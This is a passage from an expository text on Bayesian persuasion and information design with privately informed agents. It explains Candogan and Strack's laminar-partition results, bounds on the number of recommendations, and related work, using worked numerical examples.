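Conversely, the designer can produce every mean-preserving contraction of *F*. For this, Kolotilin and colleagues rely on a theorem that David Blackwell proved in 1953. If *G* is a mean-preserving contraction of *F*, then there is a joint distribution of ω and *m* in which ω has distribution *F*, *m* has distribution *G*, and the average ω given *m* is *m*. The designer can then look at ω and draw *m* from its conditional distribution given ω. Gentzkow and Kamenica's *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion* (2016) combines Blackwell's theorem with Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz's 1970 method of representing distributions by convex functions to characterise the distributions of posterior means that a persuader can induce.

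With only two posterior means, we can construct the signal directly. The designer needs a set of states with probability p₁ and average m₁, the higher mean. The remaining states will then have the right probability and average too. She starts with the block of top states whose probability is p₁. By the inequality for *k* = 1, its average is at least m₁. She then slides the block down, keeping its probability fixed. Because *F* has no mass points, the average falls continuously. At the bottom, it is no higher than the average of all states, which is below m₁, so at some point it must equal m₁.

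The sender who faced two types of receiver in the last section used a block like this for the high-cost type. She wanted him to act with probability 0.3 and at an average state of 0.8. The top 30 percent of states average 0.85, so she slid the block down by 0.05, to the range from 0.65 to 0.95. With more than two means, she can set aside the block for the highest mean and repeat the step with the remaining states. Candogan and Strack prove that this always works and that the resulting sets form a laminar partition.

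In the same example, *p* and *z* determine her recommendations to the low-cost type but not to the high-cost type. For the low-cost type, *p* is 0.6 and *z* is 0.42, the largest value the inequality allows. She can reach it only by recommending acting in the top 60 percent of states and in no others. For the high-cost type, *z* is 0.24 and the limit is 0.255, so she has a choice. Instead of recommending acting when the state is between 0.65 and 0.95, she could recommend it with probability 3/4 in every state above 0.6. Both types would earn the same as before, whether they told the truth or lied.

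### State garbling recommendation mechanisms

Since payoffs depend only on average states, the designer can throw away everything else about the state before she chooses her recommendations. Candogan and Strack call an incentive-compatible mechanism that does this a state garbling recommendation mechanism. (To garble information is to pass on a noisier or coarser version of it.) After hearing the reports θ, the designer proceeds in two steps:

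1. She draws a number *m* from a signal about ω, which she has designed so that the average state given *m* is *m* itself. The distribution of *m* is G^θ.
2. She draws an action profile from a distribution q^θ(· | m), which depends on *m* but not on ω, and privately tells each agent his part. She never recommends the same action profile at two different values of *m*.

Without the restriction in the second step, every recommendation mechanism would fit this description, because the designer could set *m* equal to ω.

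The designer loses nothing by using such a mechanism. Any incentive-compatible mechanism μ has an average state, *z*/*p*, for each action profile it recommends. The new mechanism draws each of these averages as often as μ recommended a profile with that average, then recommends those profiles in the same proportions as before. Every action profile keeps its old *p* and *z*, so every plan, honest or not, earns each agent what it earned under μ, and the designer's payoff is also unchanged.

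The second step may still involve a lottery, because two action profiles can have the same average state. In the example in *Supplement to “Optimal disclosure of information to privately informed agents”* (Candogan and Strack, 2023), the two firms are interchangeable, so (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same average state. After drawing that value of *m*, the mediator can toss a coin to decide which firm produces.

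A single agent can infer *m* from his recommendation, because each action goes with only one value of *m*. With several agents this generally isn't possible. A firm that hears "produce two" doesn't know whether its rival heard "none", "one" or "two", and the average state may differ in each case, so the firm has to average over these cases and over its rival's possible costs.

### The designer's problem

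The designer now chooses a distribution of posterior means G^θ and a recommendation rule q^θ for every type profile θ. She wants to maximise

Σ_θ φ(θ) ∫ ∫ v(a, m, θ) dq^θ(a | m) dG^θ(m)

subject to two conditions. The first is that G^θ must be a mean-preserving contraction of *F* for every θ. The second is that no agent can gain from any plan, so that for every agent *i*, true type θᵢ, report θ′ᵢ and response σᵢ,

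Σ_θ₋ᵢ φ(θ) ∫ ∫ uᵢ(a, m, θ) dq^θ(a | m) dG^θ(m)

≥ Σ_θ₋ᵢ φ(θ) ∫ ∫ uᵢ(σᵢ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ, m, θ) dq^(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ)(a | m) dG^(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ)(m).

Candogan and Strack prove that a state garbling recommendation mechanism is optimal if and only if it solves this problem. This problem looks like the original with *m* in place of ω and G^θ in place of *F*, except that the designer chooses G^θ, while *F* is fixed.

If there are finitely many actions, the solution is a finite list of numbers. In the example with two firms, there are nine output pairs and four pairs of costs, so the mediator chooses 36 values of *p* and 36 values of *z*. Candogan and Strack also show that a best choice exists, because the possible values form a closed and bounded set and the designer's payoff varies continuously over it. The set isn't empty, because she can always reveal nothing and recommend what the agents would have done anyway.

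The first condition applies to each type profile separately, so what the mediator does after one pair of reports doesn't limit the signals she can produce after another. The second condition links the profiles, because a firm compares its payoff from an honest report with its payoff from a false one.

With two types of receiver, the first condition holds because signals can produce both of the rules the sender would use if she knew the receiver's cost. The second condition fails because, under those rules, the low-cost type would lie about its cost.

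## What does an optimal recommendation rule look like?

For each pair of reported costs, the mediator can now list how often to suggest each pair of outputs and what demand should average when she does. She still needs a rule that turns the actual level of demand into a suggestion. Many rules match the same list, including some that randomize and others that switch back and forth between suggestions dozens of times as demand rises. Candogan and Strack prove that she can always choose a rule with a simple shape and do no worse.

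### Laminar partitions

Their Theorem 1 applies if there are finitely many action profiles, or if there is only one agent, who may then have infinitely many actions. In either case, there is an optimal mechanism that uses a laminar partition of the states for each type profile and assigns one action profile to each set in the partition. After the agents report their types, the designer recommends the action profile assigned to the set that contains the true state, without randomising.

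The span of a set is the smallest interval that contains it, also called its convex hull. In a laminar partition, the spans of any two sets are either disjoint or one contains the other. Also, if a set has a gap, the states in the gap belong to sets whose spans lie inside its own. We can therefore recover every set from the spans alone, by taking its span and removing the spans inside it.

For the receiver with a high cost, for example, the sender recommends acting when ω is between 0.65 and 0.95, and not acting otherwise. The "don't act" states span the whole range from 0 to 1, and the "act" states fill the gap between them.

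Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal persuasion via bi-pooling*, give three rules for a uniform state, each of which produces posterior means of 1/3 and 2/3 with equal probability. Two are laminar and one is not:

| States with mean 1/3 | States with mean 2/3 | Laminar? |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 to 7/12 | 0 to 1/12, and 7/12 to 1 | Yes |
| 0 to 5/12, and 11/12 to 1 | 5/12 to 11/12 | Yes |
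| 0.04 to 0.5, and 0.96 to 1 | 0 to 0.04, and 0.5 to 0.96 | No |

In the last row, the spans run from 0.04 to 1 and from 0 to 0.96. They overlap, but neither contains the other. (The cutoffs in that row are rounded.)

Nested spans aren't enough to make a partition laminar. Suppose one message covers the states from 0.1 to 0.2 and from 0.3 to 0.4, and another covers all other states. The first message's span lies inside the second's, but the second message also covers the gap from 0.2 to 0.3, so the partition isn't laminar.

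### Pooling intervals and revealed states

Candogan and Strack also show that the designer can choose disjoint pooling intervals for each type profile. A state inside an interval shares its recommendation only with other states in that interval. A state outside all the intervals has its own recommendation, so anyone who saw the reports and the recommendation would know the state.

Arieli and colleagues illustrate a rule with both features. It reveals every state from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.6 to 0.8, and sends a single message, with a mean of 0.9, for all states above 0.8. Between 0.1 and 0.6 it sends one of two messages, with means of 0.2 and 0.4. If the state is uniform, the designer can produce these two means without randomising. She sends the message with mean 0.4 for states from 0.2125 to 0.5875, and the message with mean 0.2 for the other states between 0.1 and 0.6.

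A designer needs infinitely many recommendations to reveal every state in an interval, so this happens only when an agent has infinitely many actions, as when an investor can invest any amount. With finitely many action profiles, pooling intervals cover almost all states.

An example with finitely many actions comes from Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*. A buyer can buy nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on. The product's quality is uniform on [0, 1]. The buyer wants the product alone if its expected quality is between 0.5 and 0.75, and the full bundle if it is at least 0.75. The seller earns 0.5 from the product and 1 from the bundle. The best rule the seller can commit to is:

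| Recommendation | Quality | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Buy the product | 0.3125 to 0.6875 | 0.5 |
| Buy the bundle | 0.25 to 0.3125, and 0.6875 to 1 | 0.75 |

The pooling intervals are 0 to 0.25 and 0.25 to 1. The seller recommends the bundle for the best products, whose quality averages about 0.84. This is higher than the buyer requires, so the seller can also recommend the bundle for some low-quality products and still sell it. The seller earns 0.5625 on average. If each recommendation had to cover an unbroken range of qualities, the seller could earn at most 0.5.

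### Carving out the sets

To build a laminar partition, the designer starts with the recommendation that has the highest mean, sets aside an interval of states for it, and repeats this with the states that remain. Suppose the state is uniform on [0, 1] and she wants three messages, with posterior means of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.7 and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Weighted by probability, these means average 0.5, which is the prior mean, as required. They also satisfy the inequalities for a mean-preserving contraction. The message with mean 0.7 contributes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to the overall mean, less than the 0.255 contributed by the top 30 percent of states. The top two messages together contribute 0.36, less than the 0.42 contributed by the top 60 percent of states.

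She can't use three plain intervals. With a uniform state, the mean of an interval is its midpoint, so the intervals would have to run from 0.15 to 0.55, from 0.35 to 0.65 and from 0.55 to 0.85, and the middle one overlaps both of the others. She proceeds like this instead:

1. For the message with mean 0.7, she takes the interval of length 0.3 centred on 0.7, which runs from 0.55 to 0.85.
2. She removes these states and treats the two remaining pieces, from 0 to 0.55 and from 0.85 to 1, as if they were joined. She now needs a block of total length 0.3 that averages 0.5. The highest such block consists of the states from 0.4 to 0.55 and from 0.85 to 1, which average 0.7. Sliding both ends down by 0.01 lowers this average by 0.02, so she slides them down by 0.1. The block then consists of the states from 0.3 to 0.55 and from 0.85 to 0.9.
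3. The message with mean 0.35 gets everything left over, which is the states from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.9 to 1.

To check the means, we multiply the length of each piece by its midpoint, add up, and divide by the probability of the message:

| Message | States | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.7 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and 0.21 / 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Mean 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.55, and 0.85 to 0.9 | 0.25 × 0.425 + 0.05 × 0.875 = 0.15, and 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5 |
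| Mean 0.35 | 0 to 0.3, and 0.9 to 1 | 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14, and 0.14 / 0.4 = 0.35 |

The three spans run from 0.55 to 0.85, from 0.3 to 0.9 and from 0 to 1, each inside the next.

### Why the carving never gets stuck

Candogan and Strack's partition lemma generalizes this to any state distribution *F* without mass points and any finite list of means and probabilities that form a mean-preserving contraction of *F*. The proof is by induction on the number of messages. A single message gets all the states. With more messages, the designer can use the sliding argument from the two-message case to find a block of states with the right probability and average for the highest mean. She can then repeat the step for the other messages, provided that the remaining states can still produce the remaining means.

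This proviso is the hard part of the proof, but we can check it with the agent we used to test whether averages are possible, who has a cost *x* and acts only when the expected benefit exceeds *x*. The remaining means are possible if, for every *x*, hearing only these means is worth no more to the agent than seeing the remaining states. Suppose the designer has removed a block that runs from x₀ to x₁, with probability p₁ and average m₁.

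- If *x* is at least m₁, the agent never acts after hearing a mean, because no remaining mean is higher than m₁. The means are worth 0 to the agent, which can't be more than the states are worth.
- If *x* is at most x₀, the agent would have acted throughout the removed block, earning p₁(m₁ − x) from it whether the agent saw the states or only heard their mean. The means were worth no more than the states before the designer removed the block, and subtracting the same amount from both sides doesn't change that.
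- If *x* is between x₀ and m₁, we can plot both values against *x*. None of the remaining states lie in this range, so the value of seeing them falls along a straight line. The value of hearing the means is a convex curve. We have just seen that the curve is no higher than the line at x₀ or at m₁, so it can't be higher anywhere in between.

The partition is laminar because each new block either lies entirely to one side of an earlier block or stretches across it, so their spans are either disjoint or nested. Any gap in the new block consists of states the designer has already assigned to blocks inside its span.

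### Replacing any mechanism with a laminar one

Candogan and Strack point out that the designer can carve out sets for any means that the state can produce, not only the optimal ones. If there are finitely many action profiles, she can therefore convert every incentive-compatible mechanism into a laminar one. For each type profile, she lists the action profiles that the old mechanism recommends, with their probabilities *p* and their *z*'s, carves out a set for each, and recommends each action profile exactly when the state lies in its set.

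The conversion leaves every *p* and *z* unchanged, so the agents' payoffs and incentives to deviate stay the same, and they are still willing to report honestly and comply. With finitely many action profiles, an optimal mechanism exists and the designer can convert it in this way, which proves Theorem 1.

This argument doesn't work directly for a single agent with infinitely many actions, because the list of recommendations may be infinite and may have no highest mean to start from. Candogan and Strack first prove that some optimal rule uses only finitely many messages in each pooling interval, and then apply the lemma to each interval.

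The conversion also removes the mediator's need to randomize between suggesting (2, 0) and (0, 2) when both have the same average state. Suppose that for some pair of costs she wants to suggest each with probability 0.2 at an average state of 0.5. She can suggest (2, 0) when ω is between 0.4 and 0.6, and (0, 2) when it is between 0.3 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.7.

### The state replaces the coin toss

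The prosecutor had to randomize with probability 3/7 because all innocent defendants were in the same state. With a continuous state, a designer who wants to send a message in 3/7 of some group of states can choose which states those are instead of randomizing.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Information Design*, compare a lottery with a partition that produces the same posterior means. The state ω is uniform on [0, 1], and the designer sends one message with probability 1 − ω and another with probability ω. The mean state is then 1/3 given the first message and 2/3 given the second. She would get the same means by sending the first message for states from 1/12 to 7/12 and the second for all others. Chen, Lin and colleagues doubt that a designer could credibly commit to a lottery in practice. Anyone who later learns the state can check whether she followed a partition, but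 can't check a lottery from a single draw.

The lottery can be removed even when payoffs aren't linear in the state. Zeng's *Derandomization of Persuasion Mechanisms* proves that, with one sender and several privately informed receivers, every randomised mechanism has a deterministic equivalent with the same equilibria and payoffs. The result requires that the state's distribution has no mass points, that there are finitely many actions and messages, and that payoffs are separable in the state and the types. When there are also finitely many types, this follows from the Dvoretzky–Wald–Wolfowitz theorem, a classical result about replacing random decisions with deterministic ones without changing their averages.

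However, the sets in such a deterministic mechanism could be very complicated. Linearity gives simple sets, because the designer then only has to match one probability and one average for each recommendation, which she can do with blocks of states.

### A search over endpoints

A partition can be hard to write down, because a single set may have infinitely many separate pieces. A laminar partition with finitely many sets is easy to describe, because its spans determine it and each span has only two endpoints. In the example with two firms, there are nine output pairs for each of four pairs of costs, so 72 endpoints determine the mediator's whole rule, the same as the total number of *p*'s and *z*'s.

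Many of these endpoints coincide or fall at 0 or 1. A laminar partition with *n* sets has at most 2(n − 1) cutoffs inside the state space. The partition with means 0.35, 0.5 and 0.7 has three sets and reaches this limit, with cutoffs at 0.3, 0.55, 0.85 and 0.9. For each pair of costs, the mediator's suggestion needs to change at no more than 16 levels of demand, even if her original rule switched thousands of times.

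### Other rules can be just as good

Theorem 1 guarantees that some optimal mechanism is laminar, but there may also be optimal mechanisms that are not. For example, a sender whose payoff is 1 if the posterior mean is 1/3 or 2/3 and 0 otherwise can use any of the three rules of Arieli and colleagues, or the lottery.

Several laminar partitions can also have the same means. Shishkin and colleagues show that the carving works equally well if the designer starts from the lowest mean. With means of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.7, she would assign the states from 0.15 to 0.55 to the lowest message, those from about 0.064 to 0.15 and from 0.55 to 0.764 to the middle message, and the rest to the highest.

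If the designer can commit, she has no reason to prefer one of these partitions to the other. But Shishkin and colleagues study a seller who can't commit and decides what to disclose after seeing the product's quality. The seller can't lie but can prove the exact quality, and will do so whenever that would sell more than the rule does. If the seller earns 0.5 from the product alone, proving the quality never sells more than the best rule does. The highest-quality product the seller would recommend without the add-on has a quality of 0.6875, and proving this wouldn't sell the bundle, which requires 0.75.

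If the seller had instead chosen the qualities for the bundle first, the bundle would get those from 0.5625 to 0.9375, and the product alone would get those from 0.25 to 0.5625 and from 0.9375 to 1. The averages are the same, but a seller with a quality of 0.95 would rather prove it and sell the bundle. Shishkin and colleagues prove that if any partition with given means and probabilities leaves the seller no incentive to deviate, so does a laminar one in which only lower recommendations fill the gaps in higher ones. Using a laminar partition doesn't always solve the problem. If the seller earns 0.6 from the product alone, the best rule under commitment recommends it for qualities up to about 0.83, and without commitment the seller would break that rule.

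### Higher states need not bring higher actions

In the partition with means of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.7, the top tenth of states gets the message with the lowest mean. This can be a serious drawback in practice. Chen and colleagues consider a school that wants its students hired. Grade averages are uniform between 0 and 100. A better company hires students whose expected average is at least 80, which is worth 1 to the school, and a weaker company hires those between 40 and 80, which is worth 0.9. The school's best rule gives an A to everyone above 77.5 or below 2.5 and a B to everyone else, for an average payoff of 0.925. No real school would give its worst students an A. Giving an A to everyone above 80 and a B to the rest yields an average payoff of 0.92.

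The loss from using only unbroken intervals is usually larger than this, but it has a limit. Chen and colleagues consider a receiver with no private information and a designer whose payoff is nonnegative and depends only on the posterior mean. They prove that the best interval rule earns at least half as much as the best rule with the same number of messages, and that no higher fraction can be guaranteed for all state distributions.

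For a uniform state, Bacchiocchi and colleagues show that interval rules guarantee exactly one half of the optimal payoff with two messages and two thirds with three or more. With two messages, they earn at least half because a message with mean *m* below 0.5 has probability at most 2*m*, and the interval from 0 to 2*m* has exactly that probability and mean. An interval rule can therefore match everything the designer earns from this message. The same argument works for the other message, with an interval that ends at 1. The more valuable message brings in at least half of the designer's payoff, so matching that message is enough.

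A designer who is willing to randomise can often use a monotone rule, in which a higher state always makes higher posterior means more likely, without lowering their payoff. Arieli and colleagues prove that some optimal rule is monotone when the receiver has no private information. This matters, they note, because banks might sue a rating agency that rated them below riskier banks. The lottery that sends the higher message with probability ω is monotone, and so is recommending that the high-cost receiver act with probability 3/4 in every state above 0.6. But a rule that is both monotone and deterministic has to use unbroken intervals, so the designer may have to choose between randomising and giving some high states a low recommendation.

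When agents have private types, the designer may not want higher types to take higher actions in every state, because breaking this order can discourage lying. Candogan and Strack work out the best rule for a seller who wants to sell as many units as possible to a buyer who knows his own taste but not the good's quality. His taste is 0.3, 0.45 or 0.6 with equal probability, and he buys zero, one or two units. The highest type buys the most on average. But when quality is between 0.79 and 0.83, the highest and lowest types both buy two units, while the middle type buys only one. The lowest type buys nothing when quality is at its worst or at its best. The seller puts some of the best qualities into the same message as the worst, which makes the low type's recommendations less useful to a high type who might pretend to be low.

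## How many different recommendations does an optimal rule need?

A laminar partition has one set for each recommendation, and there may be very many recommendations. An investor who can invest any amount has infinitely many actions, and ten firms with three possible outputs each have 59,049 output profiles. Candogan and Strack bound how many of these sets can overlap under an optimal rule. With one agent, the bound depends only on the number of types.

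The depth of a laminar partition measures how complicated it is. To find the depth, we cut the state space into as many intervals as possible without cutting through the span of any set, then count the sets in the interval that contains the most. If each recommendation covers a single interval of states, the depth is 1. The seller who recommends buying nothing when quality is below 0.25 and divides higher qualities between the product and the bundle has a rule of depth 2. The partition with means of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.7 has three nested spans, so its depth is 3.

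### One type at a time

With one agent, the incentive constraints make the information the designer can give each type depend on what she gives the others. But she can start from an optimal rule, hold it fixed for all types except one, and ask whether a simpler signal would be enough for that type.

A single agent can infer the average state *m* from his recommendation, so he always takes his best action at that average and we can leave the actions out. Let ū(m, θ) be type θ's highest possible payoff when the average state is *m*, and let v̄(m, θ) be the designer's payoff when type θ takes his best action (the one she prefers, if he has several).

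Under the optimal rule, an honest agent of type η earns some amount d_η, and the most an agent of type θ could earn by claiming another type is some amount e_θ. The designer now discards the information for type θ and chooses a new distribution of posterior means *H* for him. Candogan and Strack prove that the whole rule remains optimal if and only if *H*, among all mean-preserving contractions of *F*, maximises

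∫ v̄(m, θ) dH(m)

subject to

∫ ū(m, θ) dH(m) ≥ e_θ (type θ doesn't envy any other type)

∫ ū(m, η) dH(m) ≤ d_η for every η ≠ θ (no other type envies type θ).

These conditions are the side constraints. Changing *H* doesn't affect e_θ, which depends on what the designer tells the other types, or d_η, which depends on what she tells type η. Each constraint therefore limits the average of a fixed function of *m*, so it is linear in *H*.

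For the receiver whose cost of acting is 0.6 or 0.8, the sender's best rule gives the low-cost type 0.06 and the high-cost type 0. To re-optimise for the high-cost type, the sender maximises the probability of a message with a mean of at least 0.8, subject to the low-cost type earning at most 0.06 from the same messages. Each message with such a mean is worth at least 0.2 to the low-cost type, so she can send them with a total probability of at most 0.3, and her rule already reaches that limit.

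A rule can pass this test for each type and still not be optimal. Suppose the sender tells both types to act when ω is above 0.6. The low-cost type then earns 0.08, the same as if he saw ω. If she got him to act more often, he would earn less and would claim the higher cost instead. She can't get the high-cost type to act more often either, because the average state when he acts would fall below 0.8. So she can't improve the rule by changing it for one type alone. But the receiver acts with an average probability of 0.4 under this rule, compared with 0.45 under the best rule.

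Doval and Skreta (2021), in *Constrained Information Design*, get around this by adding a choice. The designer first decides how much each type should earn, then finds the best information for each type separately, and finally compares the results for different promised payoffs. In the example, she promises the high-cost type 0 and can vary the promise to the low-cost type:

| Payoff promised to the low-cost type | Probability that he acts | Probability that the high-cost type acts | Average |
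|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

### Why two means are enough without side constraints

Suppose the designer uses three messages with means 0.35, 0.5 and 0.7, sent with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. She would get the same distribution of means by choosing at random between two simpler rules. With probability 0.7, she uses a rule with only the means 0.35 and 0.7, which have probabilities 4/7 and 3/7. With probability 0.3, she reveals nothing, so the mean is 0.5. Her payoff from the three messages is therefore a weighted average of her payoffs from the two simpler rules, and at least one of these must be at least as good as the original.

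The same trick works for any three means. There is always a way to shift probability between them that leaves the total probability and the overall mean unchanged. Her payoff is linear in the probabilities, so it doesn't fall if she shifts in one direction or the other. She can continue until one of the three probabilities reaches zero. (The shift may make the means impossible to produce, a problem we return to below.)

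When the agent has no private type, some optimal rule either reveals the state or places it in an interval where the designer sends at most two messages. This follows from results by Arieli and colleagues and by Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2020) in *Extreme Points and Majorization*, which characterise the simplest distributions of posterior means, those that aren't mixtures of others. For example, Arieli and colleagues' rule sends two messages for states between 0.1 and 0.6, with posterior means of 0.2 and 0.4.

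### Why each side constraint can add one

Now suppose the designer earns 1 if the posterior mean is exactly 0.35 or exactly 0.7, and 0 otherwise. With no side constraint, she would use only these two means and always earn 1. But suppose another type earns ω − 0.5 from acting and gets 0.06 if he is honest. He would lie, because by claiming to be the first type and acting after the message with mean 0.7, he would earn 3/7 × 0.2, or about 0.086.

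The designer can keep him honest by using the two-message rule with probability 0.7 and revealing nothing otherwise. A liar then earns exactly 0.06, and the designer earns 0.7. This mixture again produces the three means 0.35, 0.5 and 0.7.

No rule with two means does as well. A message with mean 0.7 is worth 0.2 to the liar, so its probability can't exceed 0.3. The posterior means average 0.5, so their average excess over 0.5 equals their average shortfall, and neither can exceed 0.06. A message with mean 0.35 falls short by 0.15, so its probability can't exceed 0.4. To earn 0.7, she has to use both messages as often as she can. The remaining probability of 0.3 must then go to messages with a mean of exactly 0.5.

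Economists often replace a constraint with a penalty in the objective. Suppose we subtract 35/3 from the designer's payoff for each unit that a liar would earn. The penalty for the two-message rule is then 1, which equals what she earns from it, so the rule is worth 0, the same as revealing nothing. Both rules are optimal under this penalty, and neither has more than two means. This doesn't show that two means are enough for her original problem, because the two-message rule breaks the constraint, revealing nothing earns her nothing, and only a mixture of them solves the problem. Doval and Skreta credit Le Treust and Tomala (2019) with showing that the usual argument fails in this way when there is an inequality constraint.

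In general, the designer chooses one probability for each mean. A shift in probability that preserves the total, the overall mean and all *n* side constraints must satisfy n + 2 linear equations. With n + 3 or more means, there are more unknowns than equations, so such a shift exists, and she can continue it until the probability of one mean reaches zero. She therefore needs at most n + 2 means.

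In *Extreme points of moment sets* (1988), Gerhard Winkler proved the general version, which also covers distributions spread over infinitely many points. If *k* linear constraints define a set of distributions, each of its extreme points (the distributions that aren't mixtures of others in the set) has at most *k* + 1 mass points. The overall mean counts as one constraint here, so *k* = *n* + 1.

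### Keeping the means feasible

Winkler's theorem does not account for the requirement that the designer's distribution be a mean-preserving contraction of *F*. Suppose the state is uniform on [0, 1], and the designer sends messages with means of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If she splits the middle message's probability equally between the other two, she gets two equally likely messages with means of 0.2 and 0.8. No signal can produce these, because even the top half of the states has a mean of only 0.75.

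But she can go part of the way. When the probabilities reach 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, she can produce the means only by sending the lowest message for states below 0.4, the middle one for states between 0.4 and 0.6, and the highest one for states above 0.6. The contraction condition now binds at 0.4 and 0.6, so she never pools states on opposite sides of either threshold. She still uses three messages, but each has its own interval, so the depth has fallen to 1.

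Candogan and Strack's proof turns this observation into a general argument:

1. They consider all the optimal distributions and choose one with a maximal set of thresholds at which the contraction condition binds. No other optimal distribution binds at all the same thresholds and at additional ones. They use Zorn's lemma, a standard tool for finding maximal elements in infinite collections, to prove that such a distribution exists.
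2. They take a stretch of states from *a* to *b* between neighbouring thresholds, and a slightly smaller stretch inside it, where the contraction condition holds with some room to spare. They replace this condition with the weaker requirement that the mean on the smaller stretch stay the same. By Winkler's theorem, some distribution with at most n + 2 means on this stretch satisfies the side constraints and is at least as good for the designer.
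3. Suppose no signal could produce the new distribution. They then blend it with the old one, giving the new one gradually more weight, until the contraction condition first binds at some point inside the stretch. The blend satisfies all the constraints and is at least as good as the old distribution, so it is optimal. But it binds at one more threshold than the old distribution, which contradicts the choice made in step 1. The new distribution must therefore be feasible.
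4. They let the smaller stretch grow until it fills the space between *a* and *b*. The limit still has at most n + 2 means, and the condition still binds at *a* and *b*. They repeat this for every stretch.

The smaller stretch is necessary because the slack shrinks to zero as we approach *a* or *b*. The stretches are the pooling intervals. Outside them, the condition binds at every threshold, so the designer reveals the state. The partition lemma from the last section then gives a laminar partition of each pooling interval with the required means.

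### The bound for one agent

When the designer re-optimises for type θ, she faces one constraint that stops θ from envying other types and |Θ| − 1 constraints that stop the other types from envying θ, where |Θ| is the number of types. That makes |Θ| side constraints, so she needs at most |Θ| + 2 recommendations in each pooling interval.

For example, an investor with three possible types who can invest any amount needs at most five recommendations in the same pooling interval. A laminar partition of five sets has at most eight cutoffs, so the designer's recommendation changes at no more than eight points inside the interval. With only one type, the side constraints that keep types from envying each other disappear, and two recommendations are enough.

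The number of pooling intervals has no such limit, and the designer may also reveal infinitely many states outside them. The rule can therefore need many recommendations even though the depth of each part is limited. The bound also doesn't help when the agent has few actions. For the buyer with three types who buys zero, one or two units, it allows five recommendations, but only three are possible.

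### Why several agents need more constraints

With several agents, the designer can again hold the optimal rule fixed for all but one type profile. For that profile, she keeps the action profiles that go with each average state and changes only how often each average occurs, but she can no longer leave out the actions.

A firm can't infer average demand from its own suggestion alone. If the mediator changes how often she suggests (2, 0), firm 1 infers something different from "produce two", even when she has actually suggested (2, 2). The mediator therefore has to check that each firm is still willing to follow each suggestion. With one agent, she doesn't need to check, because he knows the average state and chooses his best action.

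Candogan and Strack write these conditions for every response σᵢ, of which a firm with three outputs has 27. Their supplement instead checks one recommendation at a time, which comes to the same thing and takes fewer conditions. Suppose agent *i* has *k* actions and *t* types. The constraints for one type profile, in which his type is θᵢ, are then:

| Constraint | Number |
|---|---|
| After each recommendation, an honest agent earns at least as much by complying as from any other action | k(k − 1) |
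| Type θᵢ earns at least as much from honesty as from his best lie | 1 |
| After each recommendation, another type who claims to be θᵢ earns no more from any action than he could before the change | k²(t − 1) |

These add up to k²t − k + 1, which is at most k²t. Each is linear, because the other type profiles contribute fixed amounts to every payoff. Adding up over the agents gives Candogan and Strack's bound for each pooling interval:

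Σᵢ |Aᵢ|² |Θᵢ| + 2,

where |Aᵢ| is the number of agent *i*'s actions and |Θᵢ| the number of his types.

For the two firms, with three outputs and two costs each, the bound is 18 + 18 + 2 = 38, but there are only nine output pairs. The bound never helps with two agents, because the product of two positive numbers is smaller than the sum of their squares. It becomes useful with many agents, because the number of action profiles grows exponentially with the number of agents while the bound grows linearly. With four such firms, there are 81 output profiles and the bound is 74. With ten, there are 59,049 profiles and the bound is 182.

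### When the recommendation is random

The argument so far limits the number of different averages, but with several agents this doesn't immediately limit the number of recommendations. The mediator may use the same average for more than one action profile, as she does when she tosses a coin between (2, 0) and (0, 2).

Candogan and Strack deal with this by approximation. If the mediator moves the averages slightly apart, each action profile has its own average again, and payoffs and incentives hardly change. They take a sequence of such mechanisms whose payoffs approach the optimum. For each one, some laminar mechanism does at least as well and respects the bound.

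There are only finitely many ways to nest a finite number of sets, so at least one nesting pattern occurs infinitely often in the sequence. The mechanisms with this pattern have a subsequence in which the endpoints of the spans converge. The limit is a laminar mechanism with the same pattern, so it also satisfies the bound. Because the state has no mass points, the designer's payoff changes continuously with the endpoints, so the limit is optimal.

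### A game that needs a deep partition

The bound for one agent really does fail when there are several. Candogan and Strack's supplement shows this with a game between two players, called row and column, who each have two types (0 and 1) and four actions (0, 1, 2 and 3). The state is uniform on [0, 1]. The row player gets ω if both choose the same action. He also gets ω if the column player's action is exactly δ steps above his own, counting 0 as the next step after 3. The column player loses whatever the row player gains. The number δ depends on their types:

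| Types of the row and column player | Probability | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.4 | 3 |

The designer gets 1 if the players choose the same action and 0 otherwise, whatever the state. The players' payoffs are proportional to the state ω, so their incentives depend only on *z*, each recommendation's probability times the average state when it is made. The designer's payoff depends only on the probabilities, so she recommends matching actions in the lower states, where she can do so often without adding much to *z*.

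The optimal mechanism that Candogan and Strack found has depth 12. They also checked numerically that every optimal laminar mechanism for this game has a depth of more than 6, the most the one-agent formula would allow if each of the four type profiles were treated as a type. With the same types but fewer actions, shallower partitions are enough for any payoffs. They also found variants of the game with more actions that need even deeper partitions.

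The general bound for this game is 4² × 2 + 4² × 2 + 2 = 66, but the game has only 16 action profiles. So the example shows that the required depth can grow with the number of actions, but not that it can grow as fast as the square of that number.

### If the state has finitely many values

Doval and Skreta study a designer whose state has *N* possible values. Payoffs can depend on the state in any way, so the agent's whole belief matters, not just the average state. They prove that with *K* constraints, not counting inequality constraints that hold strictly, the designer needs at most N + K different posteriors. For one privately informed agent with *M* types, this gives at most N + M posteriors for each type.

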